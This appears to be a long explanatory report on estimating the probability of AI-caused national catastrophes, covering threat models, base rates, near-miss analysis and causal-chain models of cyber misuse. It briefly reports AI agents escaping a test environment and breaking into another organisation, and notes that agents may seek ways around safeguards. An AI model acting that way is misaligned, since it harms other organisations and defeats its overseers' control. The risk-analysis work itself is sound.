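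A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 reported that experts agreed AI systems were not yet capable of undermining human control. Since July, the incidents have settled one step of a threat model by showing that agents can leave a test environment and break into another organisation without instructions. We can still only guess how likely such a break-in is to kill thousands of people or cost $100 billion, and near misses can improve that guess only if we treat the statistics carefully.

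### Seizure of power within a state

Seizure of power is almost the opposite of loss of control, because somebody who wanted to use AI to take over a state would need a system that obeyed. A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but members of the special forces refused to do it, and the coup collapsed after three days. If AI systems had flown the aircraft, watched the opposition and run the ministries, fewer people could have refused.

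The person seizing power might be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) suggests that autonomous weapons and surveillance might give autocrats unprecedented power, while disinformation makes it harder for other institutions to stop them. It also describes an indirect route, in which AI increases inequality and the resulting unrest leads to coup attempts.

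A scale based on casualties and economic losses can miss a seizure of power almost completely. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru sent troops to close Congress and began dismissing judges. He removed most of the checks on his power overnight, but hardly anyone died, and the economy grew by about 5% the following year.

Officials could look for an overdue election, a legislature kept from meeting by force, or signs that courts no longer constrain the government, such as when it openly defies its highest court for 30 days or removes judges outside the legal procedure. They could also look for army or police units that obey someone with no legal authority over them.

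Any one of these signs can produce a false alarm. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and Ukraine postponed its elections after the Russian invasion of 2022, but in both countries parliament kept meeting and the courts kept working. A rule requiring two signs within 90 days would exclude both countries and include Peru.

The rule would work less well against a slow takeover. A government that used AI to track its opponents, flood the media and choose whom to prosecute might still hold every election on time and win them all. It is also hard to decide whether AI contributed materially. Governments increasingly use AI for routine work, so showing that the plotters used it would prove little. A better test is whether AI did work that soldiers or officials might have refused to do.

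Preventing a seizure of power can also conflict with other goals of AI policy. Suppose a law allows only the government and two licensed companies to run the most capable models. Terrorists would find it harder to get help with a weapon, but anyone who gained control of the government or one of the companies would have fewer rivals with similar technology. Officials who counted only deaths from attacks would see only the law's benefit.

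### Slow harms and the polycrisis model

Many of the harms people expect from AI have no clear starting date. The most familiar is mass unemployment, which might happen if companies replace workers faster than new jobs appear. Bales notes that the unemployment could be temporary, because higher productivity and new kinds of work may raise the demand for labour again. But even temporary unemployment could last for years, since people need time to learn new skills.

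Shared information could also decay if persuasive, easily produced falsehoods led people to believe untrue things or distrust reliable sources. The evidence for a large effect was weak when Bales wrote in early 2025. He thought it plausible that disinformation campaigns had until then made little difference to elections, though he expected that this could change.

A third slow change is dependence on AI in essential services. An AI system might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced and still cause larger accidents, because a single fault could stop every hospital or power company that used it. The House of Lords Library describes a related danger called passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly. This may happen because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because people trust it too much, or because competition pushes companies to automate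 more than they can oversee. People could lose control this way even if the system never resisted them, because switching it off would become too disruptive.

Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that harms like these could combine into a catastrophe. Under his polycrisis model, AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will make one another much worse, and the total will be large enough to be a catastrophe.

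The second claim is the most important, and Bales supports it by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to one crisis uses up the people and money needed for the next, as the response to Covid-19 did in Britain's health system. Rich people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so the most powerful people may have less reason than others to act. Finally, people who disagree about what is happening will struggle to agree on a response.

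Interaction between harms can raise both the size of a disaster and its probability. Suppose a cyber attack would cost $50 billion on its own and an epidemic would cost $40 billion. Their sum is below a threshold of $100 billion, but if the attack disabled hospitals during the epidemic, the two might cost $130 billion. Now suppose that each has a 10% chance of happening within five years. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent, but 3% if the attack makes the epidemic three times as likely. In the second case, an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of both by two thirds.

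Bales sets a much higher bar than a national threshold, defining "catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggests three routes to it, all of which he calls speculative. A small group might hold extreme power for a very long time. People might hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could take them back. Or AI systems might seize control of a society too weakened to resist. A national catastrophe would require much less, so his first two claims could support one without the third, but only if the harms were big enough.

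Bales does not estimate the combined size of these harms, and one of his own examples falls far short of the UK's catastrophic level of £10 billion. The WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than 1% of that amount. He deliberately concentrates on cases where things go badly. He mentions that one harm can reduce another, for instance if accidents lead to better regulation, but leaves this aside. In a small example of this, OpenAI responded to the July attack by delaying its largest training runs and tightening its security. The polycrisis model is a good account of how harms could compound, but it gives no reason to think that they will compound more often than they prompt people to fix the problem.

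### Whether gradual harm belongs in the category

The best argument for including gradual harm is that it could be enormous. Unemployment in the United States reached about 25% in 1933. If AI caused unemployment that high for five years, Americans might well suffer more than they would from an attack that killed 6,000 people, yet a government that counted only attacks would record no catastrophe. A government that waits for a clear event may also act too late. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be impossible to say when people lost control, and the damage may appear only much later.

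The argument against including slow-building harm is that nobody can score a forecast without an event. Suppose Anna predicts that AI will have ruined public debate by 2035, and Ben disagrees. In 2035 they could read the same surveys and newspapers and both claim to have been right. Slow-building harm is also harder to attribute to AI than an attack is. If unemployment rose from 5% to 12% during a recession, economists might argue for years about how much of the increase AI caused. And if the category included every lasting harm, legislators would struggle to see how any single bill affected the total.

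This objection goes too far where an official measure exists. A government could ask whether unemployment will stay above 20% for 12 months in a row before the end of 2031, and official figures would show the answer soon after that date. AI's share of the job losses would be uncertain, but economists already try to estimate how many jobs were lost to trade or to earlier machines. The objection is much stronger for shared information, because it has no agreed measure.

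On balance, gradual harm is better left out of the probability of a national catastrophe and reported alongside it in separate units, much as the UK government assesses chronic risks separately. Combining the two would make the probability impossible to check and gradual harm no easier to measure.

Slow changes still belong in the estimate if they change how likely or how harmful a bounded event would be. If four fifths of a country's hospitals relied on one AI system, a sudden failure of that system would be an acute event, and the hospitals' dependence on it would largely determine how many patients died. Unemployment matters too if it makes a coup more likely. An analyst who ignored these changes because they were gradual would be basing the estimate on outdated conditions.

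## Estimating probability from past events

No AI-caused national catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. Analysts can still use that absence to rule out very high probabilities, and they can use records of other disasters and of near misses to narrow the range. Flood planners and insurers routinely use such methods, but they have much longer records, and the hazards they study change more slowly.

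### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and one year does not affect the next. The probability of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, we set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n years without an event, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the yearly probability, because a higher probability would produce a run that long less than 5% of the time.

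GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the record for models at least that capable covers only a little over three years. For three years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 100% on the annual probability. The approximation is poor for so short a record, but the exact equation still gives 63%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The record for the most dangerous models is even shorter, since the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network did so only in April 2026.

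Three years without a nationally catastrophic harm from AI are very slight evidence that the probability is low. If one forecaster puts the chance of such a harm at 10% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, the chance of three years without one is 73% under the first forecast and 99.7% under the second. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the lower one by 58 to 42. After 30 such years, the odds would be 96 to 4.

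If one fault could hit every country at once, pooling 30 countries over three years gives little more evidence than three years in one country. The rule would treat the pooled record as 90 country-years and put the upper bound at about 3% a year, but it assumes independent trials, and these countries all use the same few models.

*Missing data as data* illustrates another weakness of a zero count. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% answer, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. Investigators could overlook AI's part in a national catastrophe, for example if the attackers had destroyed their computers, even though nobody would overlook the catastrophe itself.

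### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a group of past events that an analyst treats as similar to the one in question. The table shows how many events in each class killed more than 1,000 people in the United States, over the past century for the first three classes and over about 30 years for cyber attacks. Where the count is zero, the table gives the rule-of-three bound.

| Reference class | Events | Yearly rate | Chance in five years |
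|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 4 (1957, 1968, 2009, 2020) | 4% | 18% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1 (2001) | 1% | 5% |
| Industrial accidents | 0 | below 3% | below 14% |
| Cyber attacks | 0 known | below 10% | below 39% |

Cyber attacks have the highest upper bound only because their record is the shortest. The 1% estimate for terrorism is also imprecise, because one event in a century is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.6% a year.

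None of the four classes fits AI well. An AI-assisted biological attack would begin as terrorism and might then spread like a pandemic. The terrorism record is therefore more useful for estimating how often such attacks start, and the pandemic record for estimating how many people they might kill. Loss of control resembles an industrial accident in that nobody intends the harm, but it differs in that an AI system could copy itself onto other computers.

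A narrower class fits the threat better but contains fewer events. Terrorists have never killed 1,000 Americans with a biological weapon, so an analyst who looked only at biological attacks would again count zero events. Widening the class adds events that may not be comparable. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, but including it would mean assuming that American plants are as dangerous as the Bhopal plant was.

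### Heavy-tailed losses

Analysts with few large events to study can try to learn from the many small ones. This is difficult when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning most events are small but a few are enormous. A terrorist attack, for example, can kill a hundred times as many people as a typical one.

A common model for such losses is the power law. Among events of at least some minimum size x_min, the share that reach size x or more is

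P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(1 − α)

The exponent α controls how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Events at least ten times the minimum size make up a tenth of the total if α is 2 and a hundredth if α is 3.

Suppose terrorists carry out 1,000 attacks that each kill at least 10 people. With an exponent of 2.4, about one attack in 2,600 kills at least 2,749 people, the number who died in New York on 11 September 2001. With an exponent of 2.21, about one in 890 does. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 1,000 attacks is that large, and the chance that at least one kills 100,000 people or more.

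| Deaths in the attack | Exponent 2.4 | Exponent 2.21 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 2,749 | 32% | 67% |
| at least 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.4% |

Lowering the exponent by less than a tenth doubles the chance of the smaller disaster and multiplies the chance of the larger one by almost six. Both exponents were estimated from the same set of attacks. A small error in the exponent changes the estimated probability more when the threshold lies further beyond past events.

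### The 2013 terrorism estimate

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack as large as the September 11 attack on New York had been, given all the smaller ones. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, so the largest one left was a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people.

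They then used a method called the bootstrap to measure their uncertainty. They drew attacks at random from the data, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size. They fitted a curve to the larger attacks in that set and used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. After doing this 10,000 times for each type of curve, they averaged the results.

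| Curve | Probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, minimum size re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise this as an 11–35% chance, which converts to 0.3–1.1% a year worldwide. Their main conclusion, that the attack was not a freak event, seems sound because even the lowest estimate is far from zero.

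The estimates are much less reliable as exact probabilities. The three types of curve fit the data about equally well, and statistical tests could not show which was best. Yet the probabilities from the curves differ by a factor of three for an attack five to six times as large as the biggest one in the fitted data. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be 200 times as large as the biggest attack in the data, and there are no data from that range to show which curve is right.

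When Clauset and Woodard looked only at international attacks, in which the attackers and the target came from different countries, they estimated a 48% chance of at least one this large. The highest of their main estimates for all attacks was 35%. These estimates can't both be right, because the chance for all attacks must be at least as high as the chance for international ones. The intervals overlap, so the conflict may be no more than ordinary error, but an analyst who had looked at only one of the two classes would have had no reason to doubt the estimate. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 23%, with an interval from 4% to 50%.

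Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) found in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* that the method's intervals could be too narrow. They ran the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. It roughly did in four of their six set-ups, but in the other two it did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

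According to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), critics also questioned whether attacks are independent and all come from one unchanging process. Another *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (White, 2013) gives an example of how that assumption can fail. In 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so a forecaster relying on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. In 1902 a forecaster looking back over those 40 years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

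Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of this size in 2012–2021. They put it at 19–46% if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4–12% if there were 400 a year, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. The number of attacks therefore affected the forecast even more than the choice of curve did. By most counts no such attack happened in that decade, but this is weak evidence about the method, because the forecast for 2,000 attacks a year gave a better than even chance that none would.

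### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to count, so they study the faults that could have led to one. The United States began doing this systematically in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

Nuclear plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a national laboratory reviews 100 to 200 of these reports a year and screens out about 85%. Analysts examine the rest, using a computer model of the plant where necessary. For instance, if a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is out for repair, they calculate the chance that the remaining equipment would also have failed, allowing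 damage to the reactor core.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of it leading to reactor core damage is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if the chance is at least one in 1,000. The commission documented 138 precursors in one ten-year period. The last significant one it had found by then was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, where acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

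Regulators can learn about accidents this way without waiting for them to happen. Suppose 100 precursors each had a one in 100,000 chance of ending in core damage, and two others each had a one in 1,000 chance. Adding these up gives 0.003 expected accidents. If the plants had run for a combined 1,000 years over the same period, the estimated rate would be about three accidents per million years of operation. The two worst events account for two thirds of the total, so missing one of them would lower the estimate more than missing 50 of the others.

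### AI incident records

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but nobody can yet quantify it the way a nuclear analyst would. Doing so would require consistent reports, a count of how often similar systems run without trouble, and a way to calculate the chance of escalation.

Reporting is the easiest of these to improve. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories and submissions from the public, so it is more likely to include a self-driving car crash or a deepfake of a politician than a fault that a company noticed and fixed privately. If the true number of incidents stayed at 1,000 a year while the share that reached the news rose from 5% to 10%, the number of news-reported incidents in the database would double. Different collectors also get very different totals, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and METR did in 2026.

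Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that advises against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes a partial remedy, which is to repeat the analysis with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten. An AI regulator could do the same, and should not rely on a conclusion that holds only for the original number.

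A count of incidents also needs a denominator. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients researchers studied and for how long, even when they found no harm. For AI agents, the equivalent might be the number of tasks or hours of operation, separated by model and by what the agent could access. If incidents double while the number of tasks triples, the rate per task falls by a third, but the country still has twice as many incidents.

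The chance that an incident will escalate is the hardest part to estimate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted about 340 loss-of-control incidents a month. At that rate, there would be about 4,100 a year. If each had a one in a million chance of becoming a national catastrophe, the yearly probability of catastrophe would be about 0.4%. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, the yearly probability would be 34%. A better count of incidents would do little to narrow that range.

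Nuclear analysts can calculate how likely a fault is to damage the core because they know which pumps, valves and generators stand between the two. A power company could make a similar list for an AI agent it uses, covering what the agent can switch off, who would notice and how quickly staff could take over. No such list exists for a whole country. Unlike a broken pump, an agent may also look for a way around safeguards, so multiplying their failure rates could badly understate the risk. The nuclear programme avoids a similar problem by leaving out security-related reports.

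### The 2010 review of homeland security

The US government has tried to estimate the risk from adversaries who adapt, with poor results. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, examined six of the department's risk models and processes. It found that the methods for natural disasters were close to the state of the art, but judged none of the others adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

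Part of the problem was the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which the Federation of American Scientists also uses for AI. The National Research Council considered it a reasonable way to organise information but inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism, because the three terms depend on one another. Suppose terrorists are equally likely to attack either of two stations, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. If guards cut that chance to 10% at one station, and the probability of an attack on each station is held fixed, the formula gives an overall success rate of 30%. But if the terrorists notice the guards and attack the other station instead, the rate is still 50%. The formula can also overestimate the risk, if the guards deter the terrorists from attacking.

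The committee also criticised false precision. In one demonstration with made-up data for part of Chicago, the department's index of protection rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, and analysts presented this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. If each score could be wrong by 20%, the true values might have been 63 before and 55 after.

Better data would not fully solve these problems. The National Research Council wrote that history would rarely support statistically valid estimates of how often terrorists attack, because their methods change quickly in response to defences. It cited a conclusion by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, that nobody can check a model's predictions of a rare event if no such event has ever happened. JASON recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that people can define and test.

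Even so, the National Research Council thought careful, well-documented estimates were worth making if they included their uncertainty. It observed that the most consequential decisions often have the least data behind them. Its position is sensible for AI too, since legislators will have to vote on the bills whether or not the data improve.

### Capabilities that change within months

The main objection to using past rates for AI is that the technology changes too fast. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished. A record of attacks made with the older model would be a poor guide to attacks made with the newer one.

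The error can be large even if the growth is steady. Suppose some kind of AI-assisted attack doubles in frequency every year, with 10 attacks in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. The average is 23 a year, but the expected number for the fourth year is 80. Growth also makes years without a catastrophe weaker evidence that the risk is low. Three such years give an upper bound of one catastrophe a year if the rate is constant, but a bound of more than three for the fourth year if the rate doubles annually.

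This is a strong objection to extrapolating a total, but a weaker one to using records of the parts that AI changes slowly. For example, police files on how many groups have tried to obtain a pathogen stay useful for years, as do data on how long it takes to replace a large transformer or manufacture a vaccine.

### A baseline without AI

Records are most useful for estimating how often disasters would happen without AI, which we need to know to estimate how much risk AI adds. Clauset and Woodard's data end in 2007, long before chatbots were available, so their estimate of 0.3–1.1% a year is a rough baseline for very large terrorist attacks worldwide. The estimate already includes the effect of policing at the time, because the database contains only attacks that the authorities failed to stop.

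Suppose a forecaster claims that AI will raise the probability of an attack this large to 10% a year. The rate would then be about 10 to 35 times the baseline. She might be right, but she should be able to explain whether the increase comes from more people attempting attacks, a higher success rate or more deaths per attack. If she claimed instead that AI would add only 0.1 percentage points a year, nobody could detect the change, because the baseline is too uncertain.

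A baseline for smaller events can also give an early warning. If a country uncovers one serious biological plot every two years on average, the chance of finding three or more in one year is about 1.4% if nothing has changed. Finding three in one year would be a good reason to investigate, although the police might just have become better at detecting plots.

The baseline for loss of control is zero, because people can't lose control of an AI system in a world without AI. Analysts can use records to estimate how often power grids fail for other reasons and how quickly engineers restore them, but they need another way to estimate the chance that an AI system would cause such a failure.

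## Estimating probability from a chain of causes

When a disaster has never happened, analysts can break the route to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Engineers have assessed nuclear plants this way since the 1970s. The method works best when each step has happened many times, as pump and valve failures have, even though the whole sequence has not. For AI, analysts have to guess the probability of many of the steps, but others can check separate guesses more easily than one guess about the whole disaster.

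### Three diagrams of one accident

Imagine a city uses an AI agent to run its waterworks pumps, and the agent sends one harmful command a year. An automatic filter should block the command. If it doesn't, the staff should notice and take over. In separate tests, the filter missed 10% of harmful commands and the staff missed 20%.

An event tree starts with the harmful command and branches at each safeguard. The filter blocks the command 90% of the time. In another 8% of cases the filter misses it but the staff catch it, and in the remaining 2% the water stops. At one harmful command a year, that is one outage every 50 years on average.

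A fault tree starts with the outage and works backwards to its possible causes. The AI route needs a harmful command, a filter failure and a staff failure, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets 2% a year. The water also stops if the main pump breaks (a 10% chance each year) and the backup then fails (a 5% chance), so this second route has a probability of 0.5% a year. Either route is enough to cause an outage, so the yearly probability of an outage is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 2.5%.

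A Bayesian network has arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Say the filter and the staff's screens both depend on one sensor, which is faulty 5% of the time. When it is faulty, the filter and the staff miss everything. When it works, the filter misses about 5% of harmful commands and the staff about 16%. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, as in the tests. But the chance that both miss the same command is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158), or 5.8%, almost three times the figure from the event tree.

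Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If the filter has just missed a command, the probability that the sensor is faulty rises from 5% to 50%, and the probability that the staff will also miss the command rises from 20% to 58%. The event tree would have given the right answer if its second branch had used 58%. Each probability in a chain therefore has to be conditional, which means it is the chance that a step succeeds if every earlier step has succeeded.

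For an attack, the calculation is

yearly rate = attempts a year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × q

Here p₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds if the first did, and so on. The last term, q, is the chance that a completed attack causes harm above the threshold. If there are several routes to the same harm, the analyst adds their rates, then converts the total to a probability with P = 1 − exp(−rate × years).

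### An invented attack, without AI and with it

Every number in this table is invented. The attack is an unspecified kind of terrorism, and the last two columns show the uncertainty in the estimates with AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 3 | 1–9 | 18% |
| Group makes a workable plan | 20% | 50% | 33–75% | 3% |
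| Group obtains the materials | 30% | 30% | 15–60% | 7% |
| Group gets the weapon to work | 4% | 6% | 1.2–30% | 40% |
| Group carries out the attack | 50% | 50% | 33–75% | 3% |
| Harm exceeds the threshold | 10% | 10% | 2.5–40% | 29% |
| **Catastrophes a year** | **0.00024** | **0.00135** | **0.0001–0.017** | |

AI multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5, the chance of a workable plan by 2.5 and the chance of a working weapon by 1.5, so it multiplies the yearly rate by about 5.6. This raises the five-year probability from 0.12% to 0.67%, which a campaigner could correctly describe as a more than fivefold increase and a sceptic as a rise of about half a percentage point.

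The single values hide how little anyone would know about such an attack. Analysts usually deal with this through Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. There is a shortcut if the errors are independent and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. If the range for each estimate runs from its central value divided by f to its central value times f, the factor F for the final result is given by

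(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …

For the invented attack, F is about 13, so the rate could be anywhere from one catastrophe in 9,500 years to one in 58 years, a more than 100-fold range. Multiplying the highest value for each of the six estimates would give a rate of 0.36 a year, but all six are very unlikely to be too low at once.

The average of the possible rates is more than three times the central estimate, because the true rate could be much further above that estimate than below it. An analyst who believed these ranges should put the five-year probability at about 2%. If she multiplied her best guesses instead, she would report only 0.67%.

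The final column shows how much each of the six estimates contributes to the overall uncertainty, based on the squared terms in the formula. The chance that the group gets the weapon to work contributes most. If researchers could measure that chance exactly, the highest plausible rate would be about 53 times the lowest, instead of 166 times. Measuring the planning step exactly would reduce the ratio only to about 155, even though planning is the step AI changes most. Tests of how well AI models help people plan might therefore do little to narrow the overall estimate.

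### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues used chains like this for nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets. Eight of the 20 authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. SaferAI had earlier tried to link one test of AI ability to one part of a chain, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

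The team chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping the combinations that were realistic, historically common and ones where they expected AI to help. Because they selected for expected help from AI, the nine are a poor sample for judging how much AI helps cyber attackers in general.

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the cost of a successful attack. Murray and colleagues broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail.

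Murray and colleagues' most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. Their model of an attack includes eleven tactics, two of which almost always succeed. The other nine include breaking into the network (60% chance of success), running malicious code (50%) and encrypting the data (80%). Multiplying the probabilities for all the tactics gives an attack a 6.4% chance of success without AI. They assumed that ten criminal groups each attack 200 small companies a year and that each successful attack costs about $0.8 million. The expected loss is therefore about $102 million a year.

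To include the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each part of the chain, they then asked how the estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to a given difficulty. One setting represents the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and an OpenAI coding agent had completed 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The other represents an AI system that can do all the tasks.

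Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware model. Asking people about all nine models would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts and used its answers for the other eight models. They also had the simulated experts give estimates for the ransomware model, to compare with the human estimates. The table shows the simulated experts' 5th to 95th percentile ranges.

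| Ransomware against small companies | AI of October 2025 | AI that can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4–58 | 5–64 |
| Attacks per group a year | 71–588 | 72–712 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4–15% | 1.3–18% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3m–$1.8m | $0.4m–$1.5m |
| Total cost a year | $9m–$1.75bn | $30m–$2.9bn |

The highest total for the AI of 2025 is about 200 times the lowest. The two columns overlap heavily, so the uncertainty is far larger than the apparent effect of making AI more capable.

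When Murray and colleagues compared averages, AI increased the risk in this model and in six of the other eight. The most common simulated total with the AI of 2025 was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI. This does not show that AI made no difference, because the first figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and lies well below its average, while the second is a product of best guesses.

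The risk appeared to fall in the remaining two, spying by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average by itself, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. That seems right, since changing who supplies the estimates can affect the result more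 than changing the AI.

### From expected loss to a national threshold

Even perfect estimates from the ransomware model would not give the probability of a national catastrophe. The $102 million is the total from about 128 successful attacks a year, each far below the UK's catastrophic level of £10 billion. A government would need to know the chance that a single attack, or a series by one group, causes harm above that level. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer such a figure, and that the cost of an attack probably has a heavy tail that needs separate modelling.

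Their two models of sabotage against critical infrastructure are more relevant. For large facilities, the simulated experts consistently judged that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that AI able to do every benchmark task probably could. AI models have since solved much harder tests, including AISI's Zero Energy range, so the experts' second judgment may now be the better guide.

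Multiplying a baseline number of attempts by the effect of AI doesn't work for a new kind of attack. If amateurs have never tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Analysts have to estimate the new number of attempts directly. Many routes to a national catastrophe involve new kinds of attack.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

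Small errors compound in a long chain. If the estimates for all nine uncertain steps in the ransomware model were 10% too low, the calculated chance of success would be less than half the true one. The number of attempts is even less certain. Murray and colleagues derived estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attacks per group per year, and settled on 200. They also found a count of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which probably included every malicious email or scan. An analyst who used that count in a chain that begins with a break-in would enormously overestimate the risk.

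The team could check its result for ransomware against real payments, which is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Its figures imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransom. Scaling that up to everyone the team thinks carries out such attacks gives about $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

Steps that succeed or fail together can cause larger errors, as the faulty sensor did at the waterworks. Differences in attackers' skill have the same effect. If half of all groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each of nine steps, while the other half have a 50% chance, the average at each step is 70%. Multiplying that average across the nine steps gives a 4% chance of completing them all. The correct figure is 19%, because the skilled groups succeed 39% of the time and the others almost never do. Murray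 and colleagues partly avoid this error by modelling different levels of attacker separately and by asking experts for each probability on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. Asking in this way works only if the experts also consider that attackers who have succeeded at all the earlier steps are more likely to be skilled.

Attackers also change their methods when defences improve. In the ransomware model, a gang must both steal a company's data and encrypt it. Suppose better backups cut the chance of effective encryption from 80% to 20%. The calculated chance of success would fall from 6.4% to 1.6%. But a gang can skip encryption and simply threaten to publish the stolen data, as the Clop group increasingly does. Without the encryption step, its chance of success would be 8% if the other steps were unchanged. The ransom might be smaller, but the backups would have reduced the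 risk by far less than the chain suggests. Murray and colleagues also leave out most of what defenders might do with AI, which pushes their estimate upward.

A higher benchmark score may not mean a more dangerous attacker. The earlier SaferAI study noted that no existing cyber benchmark linked particular scores to real threats, such as the ability to run a ransomware attack without human help. In the later work, experts had to estimate that link themselves, sometimes from poor evidence. For instance, the team had no benchmark for negotiation, so they used the Cybench puzzles to estimate how AI would affect the chance that a victim pays. They reasoned that some of the puzzles test cryptography, and that stronger encryption puts more pressure on the victim. AI might help far more by writing persuasive messages, which the puzzles do not test.

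Finally, a chain covers only the routes its builders thought of. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine into a disaster nobody foresaw. Checking the parts one at a time would not reveal such a route, because each part can seem to work as intended.

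### Dark Speculation

One way to find missing routes is to pay people to imagine them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows". It aims to move as many as possible from the third group to the second.

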